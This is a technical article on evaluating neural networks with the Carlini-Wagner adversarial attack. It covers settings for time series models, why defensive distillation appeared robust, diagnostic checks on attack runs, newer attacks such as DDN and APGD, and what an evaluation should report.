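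Frequency terms are similar to the smoothness term but let the evaluator choose the weights. Any perturbation is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and apart from effects at the two ends of the series, the smoothness term weights each wave by a factor that grows with its frequency. A smooth perturbation is not always the right aim. A slow drift is easy to miss in a temperature record but easy to see in an ECG, where the line should return to the same level between beats. The 2025 paper on local perturbations illustrates its attack with a perturbation that has less low-frequency content, the opposite of what a smoothness term produces.

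ECGs are a good test because doctors read them as curves. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on three ECG datasets with L2, L-infinity and the Wasserstein distance, and asked medical professionals to judge the results. The Wasserstein distance measures the work needed to move the material of one shape into another. For two series, Wessell computes it from running totals of the differences:

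$$W(x,x')=\sum_i\Big|\sum_{j\le i}(x_j-x'_j)\Big|$$

This distance favours jagged changes, although Wessell proposes it to make perturbations look more natural. In the sawtooth, each rise cancels the last fall, so the running total never exceeds 0.1 and the distance is 5. In the slow wave, the running total builds up over half the series and the distance is about 225. An attack that minimises this distance avoids drift, which may suit an ECG, but it only lightly penalises a sawtooth. Adding the smoothness term would penalise the sawtooth as well.

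Results for different distance measures are also hard to compare. Tariq and colleagues attacked an anomaly detector, a model that flags unusual sensor readings, on synthetic data with 30 channels. Attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 made the detector useless, while fast gradient sign and PGD attacks with an L2 limit barely changed its scores. They suggest that L2 attacks are harder to optimise, but the size of the limit may explain more of the difference. Over 100 time steps, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.1 × √3,000 = 5.5. If the L2 attacks also had a limit of 0.1, their maximum L2 distance was 55 times smaller.

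### Results on the UCR archive

Most tests of attacks on time series classifiers use the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series from many fields. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on 85 UCR datasets, allowing every value to change by up to 0.1. The fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy by 43% on average, and the iterative gradient sign method reduced it by 57%.

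Both attacks worked poorly on some datasets. Three simulated ones (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control) were among the six hardest to attack, and ItalyPowerDemand, with only 24 values per series, was the second hardest. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues point out that a short series gives the attacker fewer values to change. If each value can change by at most 0.1, the L2 distance cannot exceed 0.49 for a series of 24 values, compared with 3.2 for a series of 1,000.

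Tariq and colleagues included the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack in a test on 71 of the datasets and found that it degraded the classifiers most. The table shows ResNet's accuracy, in per cent, on some of them:

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic_control | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| CBF | 100 | 87 | 1 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 97 | 86 | 7 |
| ECG5000 | 94 | 61 | 5 |
| ECG200 | 88 | 50 | 13 |
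| Strawberry | 80 | 22 | 22 |
| FISH | 98 | 3 | 3 |
| Coffee | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On ResNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy more than PGD on 44 datasets, equally on 17 and less on 10. The two were within three percentage points of each other on 46 of the 71 datasets. The Carlini-Wagner attack's lead comes mostly from 16 datasets where the gap was more than 20 points, including the short and simulated ones on which attacks with a limit of 0.1 had little effect in the earlier study.

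A fixed limit for PGD and no limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack could explain this pattern. Tariq and colleagues give no distances for these runs, and no learning rate, step count or c for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The only limit they state, 0.1, is for their anomaly detectors. The Carlini-Wagner attack may have changed the series more, so the results do not show that it is stronger at equal distortion.

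The lowest possible accuracy under attack is often not zero. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran their attacks without the true labels, and Tariq and colleagues appear to have done the same, judging by their results. Such an attack pushes each series away from the class the network predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. With two classes, a completely successful attack reverses every prediction, including the wrong ones, so an accuracy of 80% becomes 20%. Strawberry has two classes, so its accuracy of 22% is close to complete success for both attacks.

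Read this way, the table for the simplest network, a multilayer perceptron, shows that the search sometimes failed. On BeetleFly, which also has two classes, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy only from 75% to 70%, while complete success would have reduced it to about 25%. On the Car dataset, it reduced accuracy to 52%, while PGD reduced it to 35%. If the Carlini-Wagner attack had no distance limit, it could have found PGD's examples too, so its settings were probably wrong for that network.

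In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Han (2025) ran every attack for 1,000 steps and let it change each value by at most 0.1. The table shows the accuracy of two undefended networks, InceptionTime on the UCR archive's 128 datasets and ResNet18 on a subset with two datasets from each category.

| Attack | InceptionTime | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 80.7% |
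| Fast gradient sign | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 45.3% | 49.2% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6% | 48.9% |

When the attacks were held to the same limit, the Carlini-Wagner attack lost its large lead. It came second to PGD on InceptionTime and led by 0.6 points on ResNet18.

Han sets c to 0.00001 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and gives no learning rate. If c weighted the margin loss, as in the original objective, this value would be far too small. In the linear model with a gap of 2 logits, the attack would succeed only if the gap closed by at least 632 logits per SD. Han's attack often succeeded, so c probably weights the distance instead, as in the older method of Szegedy and colleagues. With so little weight on the distance, the attack would just lower the network's score for the correct class until it reached the limit. PGD does the same, which would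 explain why the two attacks' results are so similar.

Testing a defense with only one attack can be misleading. Han defended an InceptionTime network with defensive distillation, and its accuracy was 57.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack but 45.7% under PGD. Both attacks had the same limit, so at least 11 percentage points of the apparent robustness came from the Carlini-Wagner attack missing adversarial examples that existed. The attack was designed to break distillation and did so on images, so its settings are a more likely cause than the method. A fixed c and an untuned learning rate could both be responsible.

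### Attacking a forecast

A forecasting model returns a list of future values instead of a class, so there are no logits and no boundary to cross. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, adapted the attack to this task. They replace the margin loss with the mean squared error (MSE) between the model's forecast and a target forecast y′ that the attacker chooses:

$$L_{\text{time}}=\|\delta\|_2+\text{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y'\big)$$

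Here f is the forecasting model. The formula has no constant c. A search for c needs a test for success, but a forecast only gets gradually closer to its target. An evaluator could create a test by choosing a tolerance τ, counting any forecast with an MSE below τ as a success, and using max(MSE − τ, 0) as the loss. The search for c would then work as it does for a classifier.

Without c, the balance between the two terms depends on the number of forecast values, because the MSE averages over them and the L2 norm does not. For the hourly ETTh1 dataset, a forecast of seven variables over 96 steps has 672 values. At the reported starting MSE of 0.386, the slope of the MSE with respect to the forecast is about 2 × √(0.386/672) = 0.048. The slope of the L2 norm is 1, so by the formula, changing the input improves the objective only if the model magnifies changes about 21 times. The forecasts in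 the study did change, so the code may scale the terms differently. For a dataset with 321 variables, the imbalance would be nearly seven times as large.

The frequency loss applies a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves, and compares the results:

$$L_{\text{freq}}=|\mathcal F(x+\delta)-\mathcal F(x)|+|\mathcal F(f(x+\delta))-\mathcal F(y')|$$

The first part of L_freq keeps the input's frequencies close to the original's, and the second moves the forecast's frequencies towards the target's. This follows Feng and colleagues' algorithm, but their printed equation has the original forecast in place of the target, which would keep the forecast where it started. They use absolute differences because slow waves have much larger amplitudes than fast ones and would dominate a squared loss. The attack minimises αL_freq + (1 − α)L_time, where α is a weight, not the learning rate.

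Feng and colleagues replace tanh with a projection that returns the series to a neighbourhood of the original after each step, with a limit of 0.25 on the normalised data. They ran Adam for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If the limit applies to each value, these steps can move a value by up to 1.0, four times the limit. If it applies to the L2 distance of the whole input, as one of their formulas suggests, the same rate is very coarse, because with 625 input values the first step alone has a length of 0.25, the entire limit.

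Each target was the true value plus 10% of its absolute value. The next table gives the mean absolute error between these targets and the forecasts of PatchTST, a transformer. A lower error means a more successful attack.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
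| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Both Carlini-Wagner versions beat PGD on all six datasets, and also on a linear forecasting model. The frequency loss improved the error by 0.001 to 0.016. Part of this small gain may come from tuning, because Feng and colleagues chose α from four values and the plain version had no comparable setting.

The targets are also close to the true future, and the unattacked forecasts for ETTh1 were almost as far from the truth (0.405) as from the target (0.420). An attack could therefore score well mainly by correcting the model's errors. A target far from both the truth and the original forecast would test more clearly whether an attacker can control the model.

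Results were mixed in the untargeted test, where the aim is to make the forecast as wrong as possible. On ETTh2 the error rose to 0.514 with PGD, 0.534 with the plain Carlini-Wagner version and 0.552 with Fre-CW. On ETTh1 PGD did best (0.531), followed by fast gradient sign (0.517), Fre-CW (0.498) and the plain version (0.490). Feng and colleagues say that both of their attacks outperform the baselines in this test, but their own ETTh1 figures show otherwise. The distance term could explain the ETTh1 result, since PGD can change the input up to the limit without penalty, while the Carlini-Wagner objective penalizes any distance from the original.

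### Choosing settings for a new series

None of these studies compares learning rates on a fixed set of time series. The published settings are also incomplete:

| Source | Task | Rate | Steps | c | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues | classification | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Han | classification | not stated | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | forecasting | 0.01 | 100 | none | 0.25 |
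| CleverHans | default | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.01 to start | box from 0 to 1 |

The reasons for tuning the learning rate are therefore the scaling arguments above and the wide variation in published rates for images and audio, not a measured effect in time series. Most work on time series still uses simpler attacks, and *GENADA* (2026) describes fast gradient sign, its iterative version and PGD as the standard first-order baselines.

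The sweep recommended for images needs only a few changes:

1. Put every channel in SDs of the training data, optimise δ directly and clip only to real sensor limits.
2. Try rates of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. With tanh and a box of width R, divide these rates by R/2 to get the same first step in the middle of the box.
3. Fix the weight of any smoothness or frequency term before comparing rates, because changing it changes the objective.
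4. Run PGD on the same series, with a limit equal to the largest change that the Carlini-Wagner attack made to each one. If PGD often succeeds with a smaller L2 distance, the Carlini-Wagner settings need more work.
5. Report the L2 distance divided by √n, which is the root-mean-square change per value, so that series of different lengths are comparable. Plot a few of the perturbed series as well, since a sawtooth and a slow drift can have the same L2 distance.

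## Checking that the result measures the model and not the settings

Early attacks on defensively distilled networks missed adversarial examples that existed, mostly for numerical reasons. The defense's original evaluation reported that attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner later succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. A badly configured Carlini-Wagner attack can also miss adversarial examples, but its log usually contains signs of the problem.

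### How defensive distillation works

Researchers first used distillation to copy a large network into a smaller one. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and uses a high temperature T, a number that divides the logits before the softmax:

$$F(x)=\text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defence has four steps:

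1. Train a first network, the teacher, at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. For a handwritten 7, these "soft labels" might be 80% for the class "7" and 20% for the class "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these soft labels, still at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. As a side effect, the second network learned to produce logits about 100 times as large as usual, and they stayed that large when the temperature dropped to 1 in the last step.

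Suppose the distilled network gives an image the logits 200, 100 and 0. At T = 100 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 1 the second probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the third is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store. The slope of probability i with respect to its own logit is F_i(1 − F_i), and with respect to another logit j it is −F_iF_j. With probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, all these slopes are zero, so an attack that uses the softmax output has no gradient to follow.

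### Why the defence appeared to work

In the original MNIST results, attack success fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. This looked like convincing evidence of protection, but raising the temperature also made the logits larger, which interfered more with the attack. When Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran their own L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05.

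Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed a somewhat larger perturbation on their distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one. If temperature has no effect, that increase must come from something else, such as the soft labels or chance differences between two training runs. They say their L-infinity attack did about equally well on distilled networks. That is fair for MNIST, where the mean perturbation rose from 0.16 to 0.18, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.013 to 0.023.

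The earlier attacks failed for different reasons. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because their gradients were zero, as did the version of JSMA that the defence's designers used, which worked from probabilities. The original JSMA works from logits and has usable gradients, but it treats every logit as equally important, a flaw that larger logits make worse. For example, if changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, although the least likely class still has almost no chance of being predicted.

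Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restores the gradients and makes the L-BFGS attack work again. It does not fix the fast gradient sign attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so rounding does not fully explain why these attacks fail.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had already shown that a few changes to an attack could greatly raise its success rate. The original attack, JSMA, succeeded on 0.45% of cases against a distilled MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner took gradients of the softmax output, divided the logits by T and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of cases and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on only 86% of cases and changed 45 pixels on average. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had designed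 the changes for the distilled network.

In that paper, the defence reportedly raised the share of pixels an attacker had to change from 2% to 14%. The 14% is probably just the limit set for the attack, because nearly every run failed and JSMA stopped once it had changed more than 112 pixels, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image.

Carlini and Wagner advise anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack fails. For a Carlini-Wagner run, most of the likely reasons are easy to test.

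### Six checks on a finished run

1. Make sure the attack receives logits. If it receives probabilities, the gap between two classes can never exceed 1, the final c is often very large, and every attack with κ above 1 fails. Carlini's L0 program stops with an error in this case, but a library may not. The remedy is to take the output of the layer before the softmax. Log-probabilities also work, because each one is a logit minus the same constant, which cancels in the margin.
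2. Print the loss and the largest gradient for the first few steps. If the loss is flat and the gradient is exactly zero, the cause is probably rounding or pixels stuck at the ends of the tanh curve. Using logits fixes the first, and moving the pixels slightly towards grey fixes the second. If the gradient is small but not zero, the attack may just need more steps or a higher learning rate.
3. Count the inputs whose c ended at either limit of the search. Failures at the upper limit call for a higher limit, but if the gap between the classes still doesn't close, c is not the cause. If the search was still lowering c in its last run, the first step may be crossing the boundary, and the learning rate is then too high.
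4. Double the number of steps. If the median distortion falls by more than about 1%, the attack has not finished. This needs testing on the defended and the undefended network separately. If doubling cuts the distance by 20% on one and 2% on the other, part of the apparent robustness is slow convergence.
5. Save the adversarial examples in the format that the real system reads, load them again and classify them. If some have lost their wrong label, repair them with the greedy pixel search or use a slightly higher κ. The success rate to report is the one after rounding.
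6. Count the successes within a series of growing distance budgets. The share should approach 100%. If it levels off lower down, the search is failing on the remaining inputs, and c and the learning rate are the first things to test.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, a paper that proposes a rival attack, report results with the last symptom. They attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with a Carlini-Wagner attack that they had modified to stay within a budget. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

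| L2 budget | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.5 | 37.9 |
| 1.0 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.5 | 92.2 | 89.1 |
| 2.0 | 98.7 | 94.3 |
| 2.5 | 99.9 | 94.7 |
| 3.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate barely rose between budgets of 2.5 and 3.0, although PGD found adversarial examples within the budget for nearly all the remaining images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the Carlini-Wagner attack levelled off at 89.0% while PGD reached 99.9%.

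A fixed c would produce this pattern. In the linear model, an input with too small a c stops at a distance of cG/2, and a larger budget doesn't move it any further. The modification could also be the cause. Testing only at a budget of 0.5 would have made the Carlini-Wagner attack look stronger than the other attack.

### A worked diagnosis

The following log is invented. It describes an untargeted attack on 100 grey-scale photographs of 28 by 28 pixels, most of them mid-grey, with κ = 0 and 50 steps for each c. The search for c has nine runs and starts at 0.001. "Final c" is the lowest value that worked, or the last one tried if none did. Failures count as infinite distortion in the median.

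| Learning rate | Success | Median final c | Median L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12% | 100,000 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.000004 | 1.40 |

The final values of c are the clearest sign that some runs did not converge. In the linear model, the smallest c that works depends on the network, the image and κ, but not on the learning rate. Converged runs should therefore reach the same c, but these values differ by a factor of 25 billion.

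At a learning rate of 0.001, the attack fails because fifty steps can't move the image far enough. They can change w by 0.05, which moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.025. If all 784 pixels move that far, the L2 distance is 0.025 × 28 = 0.70, so the attack can't succeed at any c on an image whose nearest adversarial example is further away than that. The search can only respond to each failure by raising c, so its log can be mistaken for that of a robust network or of a search that needs a higher limit on c.

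At a rate of 0.1, by contrast, the first step moves each mid-grey pixel by about 0.05, a total distance of 1.40, which is the median in the log. That step crosses the boundary on a typical image even at c = 0.001, so the search counts a success and halves c eight times. At such low values of c, no later step improves on the first one. Many of the individual distances would also be almost identical, since they depend on the step size rather than the image.

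The middle row is plausible but unfinished. Suppose that runs of 100, 200 and 400 steps lower the median distortion from 0.98 to 0.93, 0.91 and 0.905. The last doubling gains less than 1%, so 400 steps are enough. The evaluator then repeats the attack at a learning rate of 0.001 with 1,000 steps. It now succeeds on every image, with a median final c of 0.46 and a median distortion of 0.90. The two learning rates differ by a factor of ten but give nearly the same c and distortion, so neither result depends much on the rate.

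Running only the first setting would have suggested that 88% of the images had no adversarial example. Running only the third would have made most of them look robust at a budget of 1.0, when more than half have an adversarial example within 0.90. Even if two learning rates give the same result, 0.90 may not be the minimum, because both runs could have settled in the same local minimum. A different kind of attack would test this better.

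### Later attacks with fewer settings

DDN, the attack that *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* introduced in 2019, removes c by fixing the length of the perturbation at every step. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy, after scaling the gradient to a standard length.
2. If the current input is adversarial, reduce the allowed distance by 5%. If it isn't, increase it by 5%.
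3. Stretch or shrink the whole perturbation to exactly that distance and clip the pixels to their valid range.

Whether the allowed distance grows or shrinks depends on the classifier's label, so the attack never has to balance distance against a loss. Near the boundary, the allowed distance alternately grows and shrinks. Each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly falls and the search becomes finer.

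The 5% comes from the image format. Rounding makes any perturbation shorter than 1.5/255 (about 0.0059) equivalent to the smallest possible change, which is one level in one pixel. A hundred reductions of 5% bring a starting distance of 1 down to almost exactly that threshold.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN found shorter untargeted perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack and took under 10 minutes, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours. That speed made it practical to train networks on DDN's examples. On MNIST, a network trained this way kept 87.2% accuracy under attacks with an L2 limit of 1.5, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training with PGD, the best earlier method.

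DDN's settings can still be wrong for the data. Its starting distance of 1 assumes pixels between 0 and 1. On 16-bit audio, a perturbation might need an L2 distance of 12,650, and growing to that from 1 would take 194 steps. A gradient that has rounded to zero also stays zero when scaled, so an untargeted DDN attack could fail on a distilled network unless the evaluator first divided the logits by T. DDN also lacks the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence parameter, κ.

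Brendel and colleagues' attack, also from 2019, starts from an input that the network already misclassifies and follows the class boundary towards the original. It stays on the boundary instead of weighting a loss, so it has no c either. It got some of the lowest scores in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, but those scores are weak evidence about the method. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate of 5.4% is probably the share of images that the network already got wrong. Cinà and colleagues report that the original code crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image in the batch, which would explain the result.

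AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a set of attacks that run one after another. One of its losses removes the effect of logit size. With Z_y as the correct class's logit, and Z_(1) and Z_(3) as the largest and third-largest logits, the attack lowers

$$\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

This is the untargeted margin divided by a measure of the logits' spread. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct give (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the same, so the larger logits that distillation produces would not change the loss. The formula only works with three or more classes.

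A comparison by Cinà and colleagues suggests that the choice of loss can greatly affect an attack's score. APGD, the main attack in AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On ImageNet under the L2 distance, APGD scored 95.9% with the scale-free loss, while the original code with cross-entropy scored 36.2%. They point out the difference in loss but did not test its effect separately.

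### How much the implementation matters

The same benchmark includes five implementations of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, scored as before against the shortest distances that any attack found. The five CIFAR-10 networks were:

- an undefended network (A)
- a network with a certified defence, which comes with a proof of robustness within some radius (B)
- an adversarially trained network, designed to resist kinds of attack it had not met in training (C)
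- a network that obscures its gradients (D)
- a network that combines adversarial training with extra generated data (E)

The last column is the average of the other five, and the last two rows give DDN and APGD for comparison.

| Implementation | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
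| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD (original code) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |

On the undefended network, the best Carlini-Wagner version ranks 16th of 42 entries but is less than three points behind the leader. The attack's weakness is uneven performance across networks. Every version does badly on the certified network, and no library is best on all five networks, so a good result on one doesn't justify trusting the same code on another.

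An attack can succeed on every image even when its search is poor. Torchattacks succeeded on every image of the undefended network but scored only 65.3%, because its perturbations were too long. It made about 200 forward passes per image, a fifth of the budget. The L-infinity attack in AdvLib was a more extreme case, scoring 0.6% on network C despite succeeding on every image.

The success rate can also depend on the library. On network E, AdvLib's L2 version succeeded on 99.9% of images, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's succeeded on 61.2%. Anyone who used only the Toolbox could conclude that nearly four in ten images had no adversarial example.

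The benchmark limits the number of passes, so these scores understate what the Carlini-Wagner attack can do with more time. Cinà and colleagues also observed that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient and that none of the first-placed ones uses a fixed step size. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally runs Adam at a constant learning rate, so lowering the rate during the run may be worth trying.

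The 2025 summary of the benchmark, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, lists σ-zero (an L0 attack), DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistent leaders on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. Liu and colleagues reported more mixed results in 2026, from tests on 24 combinations of network, dataset and adversarial training method. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, their modified Carlini-Wagner attack beat PGD in 23 of the 24 combinations and APGD in 21, but with an L2 budget of 1.0 it lost to both in all 24. Carlini and Wagner designed the basic attack for L2 distance, so the settings or the modification are a likelier explanation for the L2 results than the margin loss.

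### When to use the attack and what to report

DDN is a better first choice than the Carlini-Wagner attack for finding the nearest adversarial example to an image in L2 distance, and APGD is better for testing a fixed perturbation budget. Both need less tuning. The Carlini-Wagner attack remains useful when the example must have a chosen logit margin, as in tests of transfer or of detectors. It is also easy to extend because its objective is a sum. An evaluator can add a term for evading a detector or keeping a signal smooth, then search for c again.

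The Carlini-Wagner attack is also a good second attack because its margin loss catches some cases that cross-entropy misses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which PGD reduced the probability of the correct class to 30%, but every other class was lower, so the label didn't change. Another attack left the correct class at 35% and raised a wrong class to 57%. The second input is misclassified even though its cross-entropy loss, which PGD is designed to raise, is lower.

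On one adversarially trained network, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 56.28%. At least one of the two succeeded on 58.12%, so each succeeded on some images where the other failed. Cinà and colleagues recommend combining attacks because none of the 102 they tested was best in every case. To combine them, the evaluator keeps the smallest valid perturbation that any attack found for each input.

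A reader needs the following to judge a Carlini-Wagner result:

- the library and its version, the input scale, and whether the attack used logits
- the rule for choosing targets and the value of κ, with the typical logit gap on clean inputs
- the starting c, the number of search runs, and the share of inputs that ended at either limit
- the learning rate, the steps per c, any early stopping or restarts, and the change in median distortion when the steps doubled
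- the success rate after rounding, and the median distortion with failures counted as infinite
- the result of at least one other attack on the same inputs

An evaluation of a defence also needs the same figures for the undefended network, with the attack tuned separately on each network. Using identical settings on both can make the comparison unfair. Distillation changed the size of the logits a hundredfold, so settings that suited one network could fail on the other.
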